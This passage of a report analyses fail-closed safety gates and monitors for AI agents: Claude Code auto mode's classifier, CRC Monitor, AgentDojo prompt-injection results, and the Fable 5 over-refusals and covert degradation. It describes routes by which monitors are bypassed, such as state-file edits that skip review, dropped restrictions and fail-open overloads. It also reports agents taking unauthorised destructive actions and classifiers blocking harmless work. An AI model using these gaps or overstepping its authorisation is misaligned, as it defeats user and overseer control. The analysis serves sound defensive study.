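The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, and it requires future harmful actions to resemble the ones used for calibration. Someone who manipulates what the judge reads can break that assumption.

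The method can also limit false blocks by using acceptable examples instead of harmful ones. Acceptable examples are usually much easier to collect because ordinary use produces them constantly. *ConformalGuard* (2026) used this approach for language models that classify emails. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also reduced the share of bad emails the model caught by 6.3 percentage points. The paper recommends recalibrating after any change to the model or its instructions.

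### CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses conformal calibration and runs while a language model is still writing. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the output is to be safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. The system can then stop the output or pass it to a stronger verifier or a person.

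In the main experiments, Schirmer and colleagues used the calibration formula to limit false alarms. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 20%, the threshold may flag at most 19 of them. An output counts as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, so the limit applies to the whole output and false alarms don't add up across steps. A stricter version of the monitor keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for nearly all calibration sets, not just on average, but it usually needs more examples and catches fewer bad outputs.

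The simpler design was compared with *e-valuator*, an earlier and more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores. A news report, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, calls the simpler design CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, and gives approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | CRC Monitor's average alarm point | E-valuator's average alarm point |
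|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions from Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful answers) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming (harmful conversations) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor caught about as many bad outputs as e-valuator in three of the four tests, and it flagged problems earlier in both maths tests. In the fourth test, Red Teaming, where people tried to provoke harmful answers over several turns, it caught far fewer.

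The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. Every monitor did worse on Red Teaming, where the researchers used a general-purpose safety model, than on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained on the same kind of data. With the same rule, they also tried replacing the maths verifier with a signal that was already available, the writing model's confidence in its own words. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught around half of the wrong solutions with this signal, compared with more than 90% with the verifier.

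The share of alarms that are false can also differ widely between models under the same false-alarm limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. If the monitor reached its 20% limit on 1,000 of Claude's solutions, it would flag 180 of the 900 correct ones and 75 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 7 in 10 alarms would be false. For 1,000 of Mistral's solutions, it would flag 52 correct ones and 592 wrong ones, so about 1 alarm in 12 would be false.

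A limit on false alarms allows any number of misses, so it doesn't provide the protection people expect from a fail-closed gate. On the maths problems, Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the monitor to limit misses. It met its targets, but low miss rates came with high false-alarm rates.

### When a blocked agent tries something else

The calculations so far don't account for how a refusal can change what the agent proposes next. Ray measured the combined effect of the blocks and the agent's reactions by running an agent with the gate in place. Under each of three conditions, a small model carried out 949 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

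| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but much of this reduction may have come from how many calls it blocked. Blocking calls at random, at the same rate for each type of task, would have left about 14 successful attacks if each had depended on a single call. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the strict gate still blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

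Tests on isolated instructions did not predict these results. For tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the strict gate's judge had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. With the agent running, the strict gate cut successful Slack attacks from 25 of 105 to 3. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.84 on the same instructions, but at the thresholds Ray tried, it blocked at most 3% of the Slack calls and did not reduce attacks. A designer who chose the judge by AUC alone could therefore have ended up with a gate that did not reduce attacks. The comparison doesn't show that the judge with the lower AUC was better, because the instruction test included only five Slack attacks and the gates used different thresholds.

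The 5 attacks mentioned earlier, which succeeded only with a gate in Ray's paired runs on 389 of the tasks, involved the strict gate. In the same test of the lenient gate, 22 attacks succeeded only with the gate and 29 only without it. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to random variation rather than the agent's reaction to a block, because the number of successful attacks on these tasks varied between runs even without a gate, from 45 in the first to 38 in the second.

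The message that a blocked agent receives can also affect the outcome. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a fail-closed gate that checks tool calls against formal rules. Five models completed 72.7% of simulated customer-service tasks without the gate. With it, they completed 68.9% when the agent was told only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint. The fuller message helped four of the models but lowered the largest one's success rate from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model tried each task once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

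In another test, LeanGuard gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on legitimate tasks did not fall in telecom, where those tasks required no changes to data. The false blocks here came mainly from a policy that withheld permissions the tasks needed, and a better judge would not have prevented them.

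Ahad and colleagues tracked what happened after individual blocks by AttriGuard, a guardrail that compares each proposed call with what the agent would do if outside text had less control over it. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised results from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. It blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised proposals, and in those runs the user never got the intended result. The experiment covered only 14 different tasks, but it shows that a block can either help or harm the user.

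In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, an intervention could also switch off the normal check on the agent's next set of calls. Of 168 sensitive calls in the affected runs, 18 went ahead unchecked, and two of those carried out the unauthorised action.

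## Harm that fail-closed gates let through in deployment

A fail-closed gate catches a classifier's mistakes only when the classifier reports some uncertainty. If the classifier confidently labels a harmful action as safe, the gate lets it through.

### When low confidence predicts mistakes

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, works out when a system improves by acting only on decisions it is confident about. The system abstains when its confidence c in a decision is below a threshold t, and its accuracy is the share of correct decisions among those with c ≥ t. According to the theorem, raising t never lowers this accuracy if and only if there are no *inversion zones*, which are bands of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is above the band.

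Suppose a classifier labels 100 payments. It labels 60 with confidence above 0.9 and gets 57 right (95%). It labels the other 40 with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 and gets 39 right (97.5%). Its accuracy on all 100 is 96%. If it abstains on the 40 lower-confidence payments, its accuracy falls to 95%, because it was more accurate on those than on the rest.

Doku calls the theorem's conditions straightforward. The experiments on when real systems meet those conditions are more informative, and they distinguish missing data from missing context. In one experiment, a system predicted how people would rate films, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it already had. The table shows its typical error, in rating points, as it withheld more of its least confident predictions.

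| Predictions withheld | Error for new users | Error for later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

The system lacked data on new users, so the number of ratings identified its weaker predictions. Its predictions of later ratings suffered because conditions had changed since the earlier ratings it learned from. A long rating history raised the system's confidence but contained no information about the change, so withholding a quarter of its predictions was slightly worse than withholding none. When Doku instead measured confidence by how closely five models agreed, withholding a quarter reduced the error on later ratings from 1.024 to 1.001.

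These differences are small, and film ratings are very different from security. But a payments gate could fail in the same way. After years of genuine payments to the plumber, it would assign a high probability that the next one is genuine too, even if a thief had taken over the plumber's account the day before.

Confident errors remain even when the theorem's condition holds. Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital cases to care pathways, and found no inversion zones. When the system acted only at confidence of 0.8 or more, it decided just 3% of cases, or about 300. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 93.0%, but about 20 of those decisions were still wrong.

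Some classifiers' confidence scores are useless on inputs unlike their training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions. The system's classifier, which was trained to detect planted instructions in ordinary text, labelled 14 of the actions as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Raising the confidence threshold could not have prevented these false blocks, because the classifier already reported the maximum.

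### What the classifier in auto mode reviews

Anthropic has published enough about auto mode in Claude Code to show where confident errors enter a deployed gate. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that most file edits in the working folder skip the classifier because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of files.

A user's own rules can also approve an action before the classifier sees it. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command, but keeps narrow ones, such as one that allows a particular test command. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive option that its author did not anticipate. A setting sends these shell commands to the classifier as well, which briefly delays each one.

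When the classifier reviews an action, its input includes the user's messages, the project's instructions and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's text. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If the user never mentioned a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that name in a list or invented it.

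When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, where Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Without the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

### Two stages and the errors they leave

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both versions on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

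| Classifier | Real calls falsely blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove the cautious first stage's blocks but never add one. With the second stage, false blocks fell from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, while missed data theft rose from 18 to 57 per 1,000 attempts. A plant that shuts down only when two sensors both detect a fault makes the same tradeoff.

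According to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an independent account of the program, Claude Code blocks an action because of an unreadable answer only at the second stage, while an unreadable answer at the first stage sends the action to the second. A readable but mistaken approval at either stage does not trigger the block.

Auto mode's return to manual approval after repeated blocks has the same limitation, because an agent whose harmful actions all pass never triggers it. This safeguard has also become weaker in unattended runs, which Anthropic originally ended after repeated blocks but now lets continue.

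The 17% figure comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and Claude then tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The classifier labels the force-push as dangerous but treats the request to clean up as permission for it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

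Even clear consent may not cover everything a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had explicitly requested and that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. Both commands matched the request, so nothing in their wording was suspicious.

*Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and giving the approver a report of what changed. In both of the paper's cases, the report led the approver to block the command, and the agent then finished the job safely. In the second case, it did so by backing up the database and running only the update. The isolated run added about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one. Two cases are too few to show how often this works, but they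 show the benefit of giving the approver evidence about a command's effects.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then also gave the classifier more evidence, such as whether a repository was public and whether a folder held unsaved work. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

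In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence of the gate's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of their permission were not. They wrote 128 prompts covering four maintenance tasks: deleting code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how important the affected system was. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and another Claude model judged whether each was authorised, with human checking.

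Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Machine Heart's report on the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the underlying counts and an overall false-block rate of 19.8%. Combining those counts with the rates that Ji and colleagues published shows where the errors arose.

| Route | Unauthorised: allowed | Unauthorised: blocked | Authorised: allowed | Authorised: blocked |
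|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Nearly half of the missed actions never reached the classifier. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, Claude often edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode treated this as routine editing. This happened most on the task of clearing out old files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. Version control may let a user restore an edited program, but it won't undo what a running service has already done in response to an edited state file.

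The exemption for file edits explains only part of the result. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it was no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one. If it had also reviewed the file edits and blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones, it would still have missed about 70% of unauthorised actions overall.

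The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. The miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as an action's potential reach grew from one object to many. False blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the affected system was important. A small action on the wrong target looked ordinary and usually passed. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier is better at recognising danger than at judging consent.

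Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because the workloads were different. Their prompts deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included actions that a person had already found objectionable. Neither rate predicts how often auto mode causes harm in normal use, which also depends on how often Claude attempts something unauthorised. The stress test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic added the extra evidence. As *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out, the test covers one product's gate, so the rates may not carry over to others.

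### The person who approves

When a gate refers a doubtful action to a person, it relies on that person to judge whether the action is safe. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands.

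Anthropic commissioned a controlled test of permission prompts through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

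The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and no dangerous command could run. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. These are good reasons to doubt that professionals guarding their own systems would catch only 13.6%, but they don't explain the fall during a session.

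The study also suggests that a person would add little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Asking a tester about everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A person might do better with a specific warning from the classifier, but the classifier gives no warning when it is confidently wrong.

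A weak reviewer also narrows the range of probabilities in which asking is worthwhile. The earlier example of Chow's rule assumed that the user always judged correctly, and asking her was cheapest when the probability of fraud was between about 0.4% and 90%. If she caught only 13.6% of frauds and never refused a genuine payment, asking would be cheapest only between about 2.6% and 3.6%. Above that range, blocking the payment would cost less.

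*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex, and that putting a gate around every low-level operation hides the decision they are supposed to make. A request to approve one payment to a new account is easier to judge than 30 requests to approve the lookups and file reads before it.

Users also turn off permission prompts that they find tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A gate that asks about everything can therefore end up disabled in many of the sessions it was meant to protect.

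Data from real sessions gives some support for replacing routine prompts with a classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. People chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

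### Gates that open when something breaks

Software around a gate can turn a broken check into a pass before the result reaches the permission rule. Programmers often write a general handler that catches any crash so the rest of the program can continue. Suppose the payment assistant's fraud check crashes, and the handler returns an empty list of warnings. The gate finds no warnings, counts the check as passed and sends the $1,400. The designer's rule blocks on ⊥, but it never receives ⊥ because the handler has *swallowed* the exception. The image-detection system that Singh and colleagues tested once had this kind of fault and recorded a failed detector as a score of 0.

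An answer in the wrong form raises the same problem. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), the guard model PolicyGuard gave invalid answers on 67 of 160 test inputs. A program that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let all 67 inputs through, while one that permits only on a valid "safe" would block all 67, including any that were harmless. The designer may not know which kind of program is running until the guard starts to fail.

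Developers often let a reply through when a check times out, because waiting makes a product feel slow. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter did this by default in October 2024, as described earlier, and a customer who saw it refuse prohibited text when it was running normally could easily have mistaken it for a fail-closed gate. The system fails closed only if the customer's own software withholds every reply until it has confirmed that the filter ran. Vendors change such defaults, so customers have to check the documentation for the version they use.

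Anthropic's Claude Code is stricter because it denies an action when the server gives no verdict. Its auto mode also ends the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. This closes the gap but halts work during an outage.

*Streaming*, where a chatbot shows its answer word by word, can let harmful text through even when nothing malfunctions. If the check runs only on the finished answer, the user has already read everything by the time the check flags it. Checking during streaming reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. Even on FineHarm, where CRC Monitor raised its alarms earliest, a user would already have seen about a seventh of the average harmful answer. A fail-closed version has to hold back each passage until the check has approved it. Claude Code allows a similar exposure when a subagent finishes its work. If the classifier flags the subagent's report, Claude still receives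 it, with a security warning at the top.

A gate can also lose the rule it is meant to enforce. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code compacts it, replacing earlier messages with a shorter version. If the user wrote "don't push" near the start and compaction removes that message, the classifier no longer receives the restriction. It then applies the default rules, which usually allow a push. The gate doesn't fail closed, because no check has crashed or returned ⊥. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold, because the software stores deny rules outside the conversation.

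A mistake in the settings can remove rules just as quietly. If an administrator writes a new list of actions to block and forgets the entry that includes the built-in list, the new list replaces every built-in rule in that section. The classifier keeps running and approving actions, but without the rules against force-pushes and production releases.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing that a forbidden action is denied and that an authorised one succeeds. The operator should repeat both tests after any change to a role, a permission or a tool. To test whether a gate fails closed, the operator can also switch off each check in turn, delay its answer past the time limit and make it return a garbled answer. The gate passes if it refuses a harmless test action during each of these faults.

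## Harm and cost caused by stopping

Refusing an action can cause harm in four ways. The payments assistant's gate may stop a genuine payment to the plumber, which is the false block described in earlier sections. The fraud-check service may go down, and then nobody's payments go out. Stopping partway through a task may be dangerous, for instance if the assistant cancels a user's old insurance policy and halts before buying the new one. The gate may also send a reviewer more doubtful payments than she can read. A more accurate classifier reduces false blocks, but it does little about an outage or a badly chosen stopping point.

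### Blocked work at the launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted security organisations and had some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as *distillation*, which means training a competing model on another model's answers.

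When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 did not answer it. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app notified the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), software that called the model directly received a refusal with a reason, unless the developer had switched on the same fallback. The gate was therefore a hard one, and any fallback to the weaker model happened after the refusal.

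Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms, so it is not a false-block rate.

Users quickly found false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered the switch to Opus, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, who saw the switch at the start of almost every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". ilsoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Some observers suspected that the classifiers also used a user's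 past conversations, but Anthropic had not published enough detail to settle this.

A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 questions from the MMLU exam to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The safeguards blocked 43, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject (15 questions each) | Blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
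| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School maths, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was a harmless one about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier was probably working as its designers intended, because Anthropic had deliberately routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus for the time being. The test covers only a few questions per subject at a single point in time, and Anthropic can change the classifiers whenever it wants.

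The harm from a block depended heavily on the fallback. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports scores of 93.2% with the fallback and 55.6% without it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Opus therefore supplied correct answers to more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points because the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. An average over all users would similarly hide much of the harm to a biologist.

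People could also notice the switch more easily than programs could. Claude Code logged it as a separate event, outside the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. When a request in a helper agent ended in an error instead of a switch, that error could halt the session that had called the agent, according to the anonymous test.

### A safeguard that users could not see

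Fable 5 launched with another safeguard for requests to help build frontier language models, such as designing the software for training them or the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic has since revised the system card's description of this safeguard, but Willison (2026) preserves the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

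The system card named three methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt before the model read it, steering the model's activations as described earlier, or adding a small set of trained weights. These methods resemble soft projection because they change the output instead of withholding it, but they were meant to make the model less competent at one kind of work, not to find the nearest acceptable answer. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and promised that Claude would still respond helpfully.

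| | Visible switch | Hidden degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects at launch | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier model development |
| Who answers | Opus 4.8 in the apps | Fable 5, with reduced ability |
| What the user learns | That a safeguard stepped in | Nothing |
| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | Less than 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic |

Anthropic clearly expected the hidden safeguard to affect far fewer people, though the two estimates can't be compared as a ratio because one measures sessions and the other measures traffic.

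Anthropic restricted this work because it might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, though the company acknowledges in the system card that it is uncertain how severe that risk is. A spokesperson later added a national-security reason, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards also keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

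*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several objections that critics raised within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Critics also worried that academics could no longer measure the model reliably, since a poor result might reflect either the model's limits or a hidden intervention.

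Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, feared that the restriction would hold back people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

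Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. This addressed the objection to secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

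Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing the hidden design, which has a real advantage. An attacker can see which requests a visible safeguard blocks and keep rewording until one gets through. The classifier therefore has to block a wider range of requests, so it takes longer to develop and catches more harmless ones. An attacker who receives a plausible answer learns much less, so the company could make a hidden safeguard narrower and release it sooner. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

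The hidden design probably produced fewer false alarms, but each one could do more damage. If the safeguard mistakes a student's small training project for frontier work, the visible switch lets her know that Opus wrote her code, and she can rephrase the request, use another company's model or complain. With the hidden version, she might spend days looking for her own mistake in code that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. She also wouldn't know to complain, so the people tuning the classifier wouldn't hear from her. This made the estimate of 0.03% hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check, whereas anyone could test the visible switch by typing "What is protein?" and publish the result.

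### Later changes in the false-alarm rate

In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though the false-alarm rate later fell.

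In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should catch, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should see far fewer fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

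Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company tells Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some requests that were correctly blocked before are now allowed, so the classifier need not have become 60% more accurate. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

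Anthropic reported both percentages itself and gave no miss rate with either. For biology, it says only that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. A classifier that triggered less often on all requests would also produce fewer fallbacks, so a full comparison would need the miss rate before and after the change.

### When the monitor goes down

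A monitor that must approve every action adds its own outages to those of the system it guards. Suppose an agent's model and its classifier each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently. Both are working at once about 99% of the time, so a fail-closed gate raises the expected downtime in a 30-day month from 3.6 hours to about 7.2.

Claude Code's documentation lists errors of this kind for auto mode. One appears when the classifier's model is temporarily unavailable, another when auto mode could not evaluate an action and is blocking it for safety, and a third when the session transcript has grown too long for the classifier to read. Waiting may fix the first problem but not the third, because it doesn't shorten the transcript.

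*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes an outage in which every request failed for forty minutes, although the main model ran normally all night. The post names no company and may combine several incidents. The safety classifier had timed out, and an exception handler turned each timeout into a refusal, though nobody had consciously chosen to make the system fail closed.

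In such an outage, the engineer on duty faces strong pressure to open the gate and little to keep it closed. Suppose 1,000 actions arrive while the classifier is down, 10 of them harmful. If the gate stays closed, 990 legitimate actions fail and she hears about it immediately. If she opens it, the complaints stop, but the 10 harmful actions also go through and may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. She may also forget to close the gate again once the classifier recovers, because nothing appears to be broken.

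Users face the same pressure, and many already switch off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. An outage that repeatedly blocks actions gives users another reason to turn the prompts off.

An attacker can also cause the stoppage on purpose. The same blog post cites research on Llama Guard 3 in which strings of about 30 characters, planted in a shared prompt template, made the classifier block more than 97% of the requests that contained them, even when the requests were harmless. If a gate instead fails open during overload, an attacker can flood the classifier and then send a harmful request past it.

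A missing check can shut down more than a single agent. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Although no classifier had failed, the suspension worked like a fail-closed gate, which blocks everything when it cannot run a required check. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

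### When the stop is dangerous

Stopping a robot or vehicle can leave it in a dangerous position, whereas stopping a text model leaves the user without an answer. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes that a monitor for robots and vehicles treat the fallback as one of its required checks, authorising an action only if an acceptable fallback is also available.

A monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to react, brake and keep a safety margin. If something hides part of the aisle and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres, the monitor should not let it proceed as planned, however high the model's confidence in the move.

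Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, used a fallback that required the car to move. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In a recall report filed that November, Cruise told the US road-safety regulator that the car's sensors had registered a collision but its software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a side impact, the car left the traffic lane by default. This is sensible after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, but it was the wrong choice with a person trapped underneath. The recall covered 950 cars, and the new software kept them stationary after a collision of this kind.

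The car had a definite but wrong classification and acted on the corresponding rule. A stricter threshold for detecting collisions would not have helped, because the car had already detected this one. It lacked a separate check, before the second movement, that nobody was under or beside it. If that check had returned an unknown, staying put would have been the safer default, even if that blocked a lane.

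### When the fallback is full

Waymo's driverless taxis had a different problem on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

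In a blog post after the outage, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge in requests for confirmation, and the remote team fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

Each car could detect that the signal at its junction was dark, which was limited but not alarming evidence. Waymo had introduced the default of asking a person and waiting as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars on the road, and this had worked while dark signals were rare. It failed because one event caused many cars to request help at once, while the number of people who could respond stayed the same. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross such junctions with less hesitation. The added evidence reduces the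 number of referrals without letting cars proceed by default.

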